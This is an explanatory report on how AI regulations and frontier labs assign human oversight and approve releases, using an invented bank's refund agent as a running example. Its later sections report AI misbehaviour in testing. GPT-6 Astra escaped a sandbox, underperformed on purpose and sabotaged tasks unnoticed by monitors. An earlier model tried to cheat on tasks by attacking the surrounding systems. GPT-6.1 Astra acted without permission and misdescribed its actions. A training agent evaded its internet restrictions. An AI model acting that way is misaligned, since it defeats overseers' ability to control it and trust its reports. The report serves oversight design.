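The person who oversees the credit scores must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret a score, and notice when something has gone wrong. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a score and stop the whole system safely. Under Article 14, overseers also need to stay aware of automation bias. At the Dublin branch, the loan officer might see the main factors behind each score, a warning that the system is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and a button to set the score aside.

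Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each score. Under the AI Act alone, the branch could let the system decide thousands of loans while one trained person watches the figures. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation is stricter. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. If a lender relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, the applicant can still demand human intervention, which one person can provide.

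The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the provider to have a written quality management system, with procedures for testing the AI before, during and after development and for handling later changes to it. The system must also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff in each of these areas, much like the responsibility chart that many companies already have. The article doesn't specify who signs a release, or whether the testers may report to the developers' manager.

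The provider can scale these arrangements to its size, and the amended text specifically mentions small companies and start-ups. At a start-up of eight people, one founder might be responsible for testing, record-keeping and incident reports. The start-up must still be as rigorous as the Act requires, but it can do so without a second reviewer. A bank that builds its own scoring system can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules in EU financial law. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after release and serious incident reporting.

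Before selling the system, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which must give the signatory's name and function. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the underlying assessment itself. One person at the company that profits from the sale can therefore give the final approval, leaving market surveillance authorities to find non-compliant systems later.

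### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the Dublin branch to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the refund agent were a high-risk system, Reviewer 12's position would be hard to defend under this standard. She can reject a refund, so she has some authority, but one line of text and a green button give her very little support.

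Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified. The branch could assign an officer to each loan or a small team to the whole system. It doesn't need a committee, and the overseers don't have to include compliance staff.

The branch must also monitor the system while using it. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the supplier or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Somebody at the branch therefore needs the power to switch the system off, although the article does not specify who. A bank fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, so the branch may not need a separate monitoring process.

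Deployers, like providers, must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives no figure for recruitment or any other use. A recruitment firm that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants may break the rule if it deletes its logs after exactly six months. If a rejected applicant alleges discrimination in the eighth month, nobody can check the ranking against the log. A bank keeps these logs with its other financial services records, which often have much longer retention periods.

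The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the supplier runs the scoring system on its own servers, the branch may have no logs to keep, so its contract should guarantee access to them.

### Two people for a face match

The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for the remote biometric identification covered by Article 14(5). These systems compare people's faces or other bodily features with a database to identify them, usually from a distance and without their participation. The rule does not cover a banking app that checks whether a customer's face matches her passport photo, because the app only confirms the identity she claims.

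Suppose a football club uses cameras to look for banned supporters in a crowd, in a country whose law allows it. If the system flags a man, nobody at the club may act on the identification, for example by turning him away, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A steward who has never learned to compare faces doesn't count as one of the two.

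For these systems, Article 12 requires the log to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the image that produced the match, and which two people verified it. The provider also has a duty under Article 14 to build in or specify measures that ensure this double check. For instance, it could hide the alert from staff at the gate until two accounts have confirmed the match.

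The reason is in recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. The copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya refers to the significant consequences for people when certain biometric systems make an incorrect match. Even an accurate system can make many such mistakes. If it wrongly flags one innocent visitor in 1,000, a crowd of 20,000 produces about 20 false matches. If five banned supporters also turn up and the system finds all of them, 20 of its 25 matches are wrong.

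In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he hadn't committed and held him for about 30 hours. A facial recognition search had linked his driving-licence photo to a poor image from a security camera. A security contractor had supposedly confirmed the match by picking him out of a set of photographs, but she had only watched the same footage.

With the right training and authority, she might have satisfied Article 14(5), because the rule doesn't require the second person to use different evidence. Under Recital 73, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

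The club's camera operator and a colleague at the next desk could therefore be the two verifiers. The word "separately" seems to rule out checking the screen together. But neither the article nor the recital settles whether the colleague may know the operator's answer before giving her own, which could affect how many errors she catches.

The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception makes practical sense because a small border post may have only one trained officer at night, and police looking for an abducted child may not have time to find a second verifier. But it covers the uses in which a false match can do the most damage, since a mistake by the police can put a man in a cell, not just make him miss a football match as the club's mistake would.

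Article 26 also requires police to get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, when they search recorded footage for a suspect or a convicted person. The main exception is the first identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts. If authorisation is refused, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They also may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output. Authorisation does not replace the second verifier, because a judge who authorises the search does not compare the two faces.

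The reasoning in recital 73 would justify a much wider rule. A missed bleed on a head scan or a refused mortgage can do as much harm as a wrong face match, but the Act doesn't require a second reviewer for either. One plausible distinction, which isn't in the recital, is that two people can each compare a pair of photographs in seconds, whereas a second radiologist has to read the whole scan. The man at gate 4 also had no chance to explain himself before the system picked him out, while a mortgage applicant at least knows somebody is assessing her.

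### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The other high-risk duties follow the same timetable. The earlier date applies to the Dublin branch's scoring system, and the later one would probably apply to an AI tool for head scans, as a medical device.

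The standards matter because the Act's wording is general. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft standards on about ten subjects, including logging and human oversight. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who complies with it also complies with the matching part of the Act. A provider can use other means, but must then show that they work.

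Two logging standards are in development. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026. The catalogue entry in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives the standard's publication date as 14 June 2027, which would leave providers of Annex III systems less than six months to adapt. The European one, prEN 18229-1, was further behind. It went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

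The draft on human oversight is a later part of the same European series. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, dates the draft to September 2026 and describes it as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it is unlikely to settle how many loan officers the Dublin branch needs. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft on quality management, which translates Article 17 into controls a company can audit, has been out since October 2025.

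In the meantime, companies can use guides from national authorities such as AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Its *Human oversight guideline* goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, with a separate section on biometric identification. Its *Quality management system guideline* has about seven pages on the accountability framework and one or two each on communication, documentation and resources. The guides don't carry the legal presumption that a cited standard does.

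### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They aren't legally binding, but MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk.

Institutions can adopt the guidelines in two phases. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The first phase covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers the institution's capability and its controls over an AI system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence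 Risk Management*. A bank in Singapore therefore has to know which AI systems it has, and who is responsible for them, a year before it has to show that it tests and monitors them rigorously.

The board and senior management are responsible for overseeing AI risk. The institution keeps an inventory of its AI uses. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), the inventory should give details of each use, such as its approved purpose, its training data and the people accountable for it. The inventory records systems, so the bank still needs a log to show who approved a particular loan.

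MAS's 2025 consultation draft proposed dedicated cross-functional oversight for institutions with material exposure to AI risk, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. But when it issued the final guidelines, MAS stated that institutions "need not establish a dedicated AI committee solely to meet this expectation" and can use existing structures that provide adequate oversight and coordinate across functions.

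An insurer could therefore add AI to the agenda of its existing risk committee, as long as security and compliance take part. This seems sensible, since a dedicated AI committee might have handled the case of the 31 files no better. The risk is that the committee has too many other items on its agenda and runs out of time before it gets to AI.

The controls should depend on how much harm poor performance could do and how much autonomy the system has. The Straits Times reports that basic policies, such as a ban on entering clients' confidential information, are enough for uses like proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stronger controls. The refund agent would be in between, since each refund is small but the agent pays most of them by itself.

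An institution remains accountable for AI that it buys. The Business Times reports that an institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a third party's service if it can't bring the service's risk within its own limits. MAS has not yet decided what further expectations to set for agents and plans to consult the industry in 2027. Until then, a Singapore bank can turn to IMDA's voluntary framework for guidance on when an agent needs approval.

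### The FCA's examples

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice, which create no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. They cover AI that a firm builds or buys, AI embedded in other software, and tools that staff use to support their decisions. The FCA expects to update them as the technology changes.

The Paypers describes the clearest case on approval, a firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deploying them. At the invented bank, such a panel could have asked in advance whether an agent should decide claims from recently bereaved customers. The protection it gives would depend on whether it can refuse a proposal or only comment on it. The FCA presents the panel as one firm's solution, and other firms don't have to copy it.

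The FCA's main example on escalation is firms that deployed AI before they had set up governance. The National Law Review reports that adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Suppose the bank had launched its agent without deciding who could stop it. Reviewer 12 notices the same forged receipt on several claims and emails the operations manager, who thinks fraud is a matter for the security officer. The security officer is waiting for someone to confirm that the refunds were wrong, and meanwhile the agent keeps paying them. The FCA wants firms to build escalation routes into each use of AI at the design stage, with a named senior manager responsible. It doesn't set the error rate or the amount of money that should trigger an escalation.

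Approval can also fail because of a supplier. A bank that learns of a new model on the day it arrives can't meaningfully approve its release. The National Law Review describes a firm that had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the underlying model. The FCA considers it good practice for firms to manage suppliers so that they can anticipate and plan for model updates.

A firm can't breach the FCA's published examples, because its legal obligations come from existing rules. The FCA requires firms to keep orderly records of their business, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime determines who is accountable. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA emphasises that firms should not treat AI governance as a separate compliance exercise. If a firm wrongly refuses 900 claims, the FCA could act under the rules on treatment of consumers and might well ask why the firm ignored a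 published warning. Mondaq sees the publication as a strong sign that AI governance is becoming a higher priority for the FCA.

### US federal agencies and Illinois

US bank supervisors have left generative and agentic AI outside their model risk guidance, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has set fairly specific rules for the government's own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires each federal agency to have a chief AI officer. The larger agencies must also convene an AI governance board, a kind of committee that a Singapore bank need not have. The agency's deputy head or an equivalent official chairs the board, and its members come from areas such as IT, cybersecurity, data and budget.

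The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. For example, before an agency uses AI to recommend which disability claims to refuse, it must test the system and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data and likely effects. Someone in the agency who didn't develop the system reviews the assessment independently, and an identified official signs to accept the risk.

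While the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give claimants a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't prescribe particular log entries. It also doesn't require the governance board to approve each system, or a second official to check each refusal.

The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after consulting other relevant officials. The officer must explain in writing why compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must also track waivers and report them to OMB. This flexibility is reasonable for a disaster agency during a hurricane, but much then depends on one official's willingness to refuse a colleague. The memorandum is also easier to change than a statute, and OMB replaced the previous one after about a year.

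Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of companies that develop frontier models. An annual auditor doesn't approve releases, and if a laboratory launches a model every three months, several could be in use before the auditor examines any of them. But the auditor can compare what the laboratory promised with what it did over the whole year, including whether it answered its own testers' objections. If the laboratory picks and pays the auditor, the auditor will also face some of the pressure that internal validators face. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but only as a voluntary commitment.

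New York City's experience suggests that an audit requirement can achieve little if its scope is vague. Since 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for these summaries from 391 employers and found 18. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers themselves judge whether their tools are covered. Illinois should have an easier time, since frontier developers are few and well known.

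### How many reviewers the rules demand

| Rules | Who must be assigned | What the organisation must record | Who must approve | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI generally | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | Automatic event logs, kept at least six months | The provider, before sale; nobody for each output | Number of overseers, their department, most log fields |
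| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | At least two competent verifiers | Times, database, matched image, verifiers' identities | Both verifiers, before anyone acts on a match | Whether the two come from the same organisation |
| MAS guidelines | Board and senior management; accountable people for each use | Inventory of AI uses | Whoever the institution's own policies name | Committee structure, controls in proportion to risk |
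| FCA | An accountable senior manager | Orderly business records | Whoever the firm's own process names | Panels, escalation triggers, number of signatures |
| OMB memorandum, high-impact AI | Chief AI officer; governance board in larger agencies | Impact assessment, waivers | An official who accepts the risk, after independent review | Who checks individual decisions, and how often |

Article 14(5) is the only one of these rules that requires two people to check the same decision. OMB requires one person to review the assessment, another to accept the risk, and the board to coordinate AI use across the agency. SB 315 adds an outsider who reviews the past year. One capable person with the authority to intervene can satisfy the rules for the loan officer in Dublin, the insurer in Singapore and the bank that refunds card payments, provided the organisation can show who answers for the system.

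Inspectors can check the number of reviewers more easily than they can judge whether a reviewer is capable. An inspector can confirm from a log in a few minutes that two people verified a face match. But the inspector has to read a loan officer's decisions, see what her screen shows and ask what happened the last time she rejected a score to find out whether she is competent and free to disagree. A compliance department preparing for an inspection may therefore find it safer to add a signature than to improve its existing reviewer, even though most of these rules call for a more capable reviewer.

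## How release decisions are signed off

The invented bank would learn more from a procedure that records what each person examined and ends with one person's decision than from collecting five signatures for every release. It could use this procedure for its next proposal, in which the operations manager wants to raise the limit on claims the refund agent can pay by itself from £200 to £1,000. Of the 4,000 monthly claims above £200, 3,400 are for £1,000 or less, and they average £420. The agent would therefore decide another £1.4 million of claims a month without individual human review.

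### Raising the limit to £1,000

The manager's first draft reads "raise the limit to £1,000", which could mean £1,000 per payment or per claim. A per-payment limit would let the agent split a larger refund into two payments, so she changes the wording to "£1,000 per claim in total".

The bank then assigns the proposal a risk tier, which determines how much review it gets. New wording for the agent's letters is in the lowest tier, so a team leader can approve it. A proposal in the top tier needs an independent test and a written statement from each function. Compliance chooses the tier, because the operations manager could save herself weeks of work by choosing a low one. Compliance puts the new limit in the top tier, partly because of the risk of fraud. If criminals find a forged receipt that fools the agent and use it on 100 claims a day, they can steal £20,000 a day under the old limit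 and £100,000 under the new one.

For the evidence file, the validators next run the agent on 1,000 past claims of between £200 and £1,000. Reviewer 12 gave some of the original approvals after thirteen seconds, so the validators can't assume those approvals were right. Instead, experienced handlers decide each claim again without seeing the original decision. The agent gets 30 claims wrong, or 3%. With a sample of this size, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 4%. At 3%, the agent would make about 100 mistakes a month on 3,400 claims.

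The change would add fewer than 100 mistakes, though, because some already get past the reviewers. Reviewers reject 1% of the agent's recommendations, which would be 34 of the 3,400. If all 34 rejections are right, removing the reviewers adds 34 mistakes a month, and the other 68 or so are happening already. The file should give both figures so that readers don't overestimate the harm of the proposal or overlook that the present arrangement misses about twice as many mistakes as it catches.

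The file also has to list what the test left out. The compliance officer has read this list first since the 900 wrong refusals in April. The sample contains no phone claims and only 50 claims from customers over 75. The agent got four of those 50 wrong, but 50 claims are too few to show whether it treats older customers worse.

Each function then writes its own statement, without seeing the others':

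| Function | What it examined | Conclusion | What it did not examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Past claims, staffing | In favour; can recheck 100 claims a week | Fraud |
| Security | Payment permissions; 200 attempts to split or redirect a refund | In favour, except for cards added in the last 30 days | Whether refunds are correct |
| Compliance | Results by age group; reasons given to customers | Against for phone claims; wants more tests for customers over 75 | Software permissions |
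| Validation | 1,000 past claims | Error rate of about 3% | Phone claims |

The governance committee has to agree to the increase because it set the £200 limit. It raises the maximum the agent may pay on its own to £1,000 and lets the operations director decide whether the current version is good enough to use that limit. The director alone therefore decides on the release, and can lower the limit without waiting for the committee's quarterly meeting.

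The director approves the new limit with conditions. Phone claims and recently added cards stay at £200. Staff will recheck 400 randomly chosen claims in the first month, and the limit returns to £200 if they find more than 20 wrong decisions. At an error rate of 3% they should find about 12, so more than 20 would be unlikely to be due to chance. The payment software enforces the limits for phone claims and new cards. Telling the agent to "be careful with new cards" would be a much weaker safeguard, because the agent could misread the instruction.

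The approval expires after three months. If nobody renews it, the software restores the £200 limit, so the approval can't stay in force through neglect, as the airline exception could. But the expiry date protects the bank only if it can still do the work by hand. Around 3,000 claims a month would go back to the reviewers, and by then the operations manager may have moved most of the reviewers to other jobs. In that case, the director would have to renew the approval whatever the evidence showed. The Paypers reports that the FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options for their AI systems, and the fallback for this system is a team of trained reviewers.

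Some changes should reopen the decision before it expires. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) gives three examples: a vendor substitutes a new model, gets wider access to customer information, or switches on features that nobody considered in the original review. It advises companies to keep the vendor's change notices with their own decisions about them. Existing contracts may not entitle the customer to adequate notice. Without it, the bank could find out about a new model from its error rate.

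The bank could rerun the 1,000 test claims after each small change and call the reviewers back only if the results differ noticeably, since reopening the decision after every change would mean reviewing the agent permanently. A new model, a new type of claim or wider access to data would reopen the decision even if the test results stayed the same, because the test set wouldn't cover the new risk.

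### Advice, vetoes and votes

In this procedure, the compliance officer advises and the director decides. If the officer had a veto, the director couldn't approve the higher limit for phone claims against her objection, even if the disputes department strongly wanted it. A veto protects against a director who ignores good advice. But as long as the officer is accountable for unfair refusals and not for slow refunds, blocking a change has few consequences for her, so she may use the veto too often.

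The bank could let her hold a release for ten working days and allow the director to override her only with written reasons, copied to the governance committee. This works better than advice alone because the director has to answer her objection, and it is safer than an absolute veto when the objection is mistaken. An absolute veto makes sense for a few matters, such as a release that would break the law.

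Voting on a release has drawbacks under both unanimity and majority rule. If the vote must be unanimous, each reviewer has a veto. Suppose five reviewers each wrongly object to one sound proposal in 20, independently of one another. At least one of them will then object to about 23% of sound proposals. Majority rule blocks almost none of these proposals, but it lets four people who never looked at phone claims outvote the one who did. Voting makes more sense when everyone has judged the same question on the same evidence, as when the committee decides how much money the bank should let any agent pay on its own.

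Reviews can run in sequence or in parallel. In a sequence, security can fix a permission before compliance spends a week on a version that will change, and a rejection at the first stage saves the later reviewers' time. But later reviewers see the earlier signatures, and the fifth person to sign may find it awkward to disagree with four colleagues. Parallel reviews are quicker and keep the first judgments separate, but they can miss problems that only appear when two findings are combined. The bank can have the functions write their statements in parallel, then meet for an hour to read each other's. Anyone who changes their mind at the meeting adds a note to their statement and leaves the original in place.

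Dissent should stay attached to the approval, next to the decider's reply, and it is most useful when it is specific. If a compliance officer writes "I expect more than 5% of decisions on claimants over 75 to be wrong", the bank can check that when the approval expires. A vague objection, such as "Compliance has concerns about older customers", protects the officer whatever happens. Being specific also makes people think before objecting, since their colleagues will be able to see whether they were right.

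An emergency route needs separate rules for stopping the agent and for giving it more freedom. The person on duty overnight should be able to cut the limit to £200 without anyone else's approval and explain later. Raising it in a hurry, for instance after the airline collapse, should require two people, one of them from outside operations, and the increase should end automatically after 72 hours. The bank should also count these approvals, because granting one every fortnight would mean the emergency route had become routine.

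### What a signature asserts

All five signatories of the April release signed under the word "approved". That could mean they had run a test, checked a permission or relied on somebody else's report, so the director could count five checks of the phone claims even though nobody had checked them.

On a better form, each signatory states what they did. Anyone who writes "I tested this" also has to record what they ran, on which version, and what they found. "I read the test report" is a weaker claim, but still useful if the signatory knows enough to notice that the tests left out a group of customers. "I saw this" shows only that the person knew about the change. The head of the call centre might reasonably sign that, because her staff will have to answer customers' questions, and her signature does harm only if someone counts it as a review.

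The director signs a different statement, "I accept the remaining risk". For the new limit, the director would be accepting about 100 wrong decisions a month, unknown performance for customers over 75, and the listed conditions. Directors are more likely to ask about these figures if they have to write them above their name.

### How OpenAI approves a model

Frontier laboratories make the same kind of decision about systems that could do far more damage. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

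OpenAI uses two risk tiers. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented way of causing such harm. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, but for a Critical model it requires them during development.

OpenAI prepares the evidence itself, in two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the results of tests on what the model can do. The Safeguards Report covers the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel ones in the policy of its competitor Anthropic.

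Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or an outside expert's opinion, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

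The group is advisory. Management can decide without it, and under the framework the group has no power to "filibuster". Management also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who has the final word within the group. A member who keeps recommending delay therefore depends for her reappointment on the people she is delaying. The bank's validators would have the same difficulty if they reported to an operations director who had promised a launch in March. Only the board can overrule the chief executive in this procedure, so what its committee sees, and when, matters a great deal. The board can order OpenAI to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

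Several parts of OpenAI's framework resemble the bank's procedure. A significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers train it further, can require a new review. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. The group can use an emergency route for a fast-developing risk of severe harm. But an approval has no expiry date, and the framework has no rule on recording a member's dissent.

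OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The argument is that safeguards on one model do little good if an equally dangerous model is available without them. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has increased, and it does so under commercial pressure.

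The procedure has grown in stages. OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in an earlier trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and announced the board committee in May 2024. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee's job was to oversee major model releases. In May 2026, when it published a companion document about its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

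OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers research, internal use and release, with a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The board committee still has oversight. But the post says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. This could be loose wording in a summary, or it could mean some decisions no longer go to the group.

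### Other designs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a capability report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the final decision on whether to deploy. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects part of the board.

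Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff prepared a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a model had reached one of the framework's capability thresholds, the company could make it generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. The framework named several internal councils that might fill this role for Google's models, which makes it harder to say who would be accountable for a bad release.

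Both companies have since revised these documents, so they illustrate alternatives to OpenAI's design but may not describe how either company works today. Anthropic's arrangement had one clear advantage for a board, which received the papers before the release, when an objection was easier to act on. Neither design gave the final decision to anyone outside the company.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

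GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out such capabilities. By 1 September it had settled the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to escape the browser's sandbox, the isolated space meant to contain an attack, and run commands on the computer itself.

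OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a condition much like the bank's treatment of new cards. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and more defenders were to get access later. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

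OpenAI published some of its evidence. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had no evidence that it hid reasoning inside ordinary text, and found it less likely overall to break safety restrictions. A decision-maker could reasonably accept this risk, as long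 as they knew about it.

Both posts use "we" throughout, so readers outside OpenAI can't tell from them who approved the release. Under the 2025 framework, it should have been the chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Neither post mentions the group, its recommendation, any dissent, or a review by the board committee. The group and the committee may have fulfilled their roles, but the posts don't show whether they did.

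The standard is unclear too. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Path to Astra* explains that safeguards must protect against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, describes what OpenAI has done about each, and concludes that these measures are sufficient. It doesn't state what result would have been insufficient. By contrast, the bank's director set the limit of 20 wrong decisions in advance, and could later show that they had followed a rule.

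OpenAI paused some of the training for two weeks and restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. It lost time by doing this, which counts in its favour. But without knowing who approved the restart or what the requirements were, outsiders have to take the company's word that it met them.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that later that month the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. OpenAI had found that Astra stayed within its authorised scope more reliably. Both findings could be right, because the two organisations ran different tests. A release file with only OpenAI's tests would have looked more reassuring than one that also included the Institute's.

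### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

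According to Mint, the new model persisted better with difficult tasks, but it also sometimes continued without asking permission and described its own actions inaccurately. These problems may well be connected to its persistence, since training a model not to give up can also encourage it to work around obstacles. The bank would face a similar problem if a new version of its refund agent closed more claims by guessing missing order numbers.

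Jain explained the decision publicly, but that doesn't establish who made it. It could have been the head of safety, the chief executive or a delegate, with or without a recommendation from the advisory group. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations but doesn't identify them. An outsider therefore can't check the scores, the pass mark, or whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the scores.

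The decision is still better evidence that safety review affects releases than a policy document would be. OpenAI would have had little reason to give up a launch a day before its developer conference if its safety review had no influence. But one refusal can't show how often reviewers are overruled. Finding that out would require the files on the releases that went ahead.

A release review also cannot prevent incidents that happen before anyone proposes a release. On 20 September, according to Mint, an agent in training at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody was proposing to release it.

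OpenAI has accordingly put more checks earlier in development. Its *Safety overview* describes an alignment test that can block a model before staff use it internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used to improve agents. It treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

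### The White House accord

The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits" in full.

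Each company agrees to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that prevent the models from hacking into systems. An internal team is responsible for ensuring that these controls work and that any problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor or evaluator.

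This is close to the three lines model with an outsider added. Its most useful feature is that the auditor can report directly to the board. If an auditor found that a laboratory's monitoring had missed half of the test attacks, the board would hear of it, not only a chief executive who wanted to launch within days.

A laboratory's control could be "operating as intended" and still be too weak, like the bank's thirteen-second approvals. Someone also has to ask whether the control was designed well enough, and the accord doesn't clearly make that the auditor's job.

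None of the four layers requires approval before a release. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems identified, but the accord sets no deadline for the fixes and does not require a launch to wait for them. A company could release a model in March, fix a serious fault in June, and still comply with every clause. A company could also choose to let its committee delay launches, and OpenAI's board can already reverse them.

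Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore assess the same monitoring system by different but respectable methods and reach different verdicts. The companies will meet to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair when a company can choose its own auditor.

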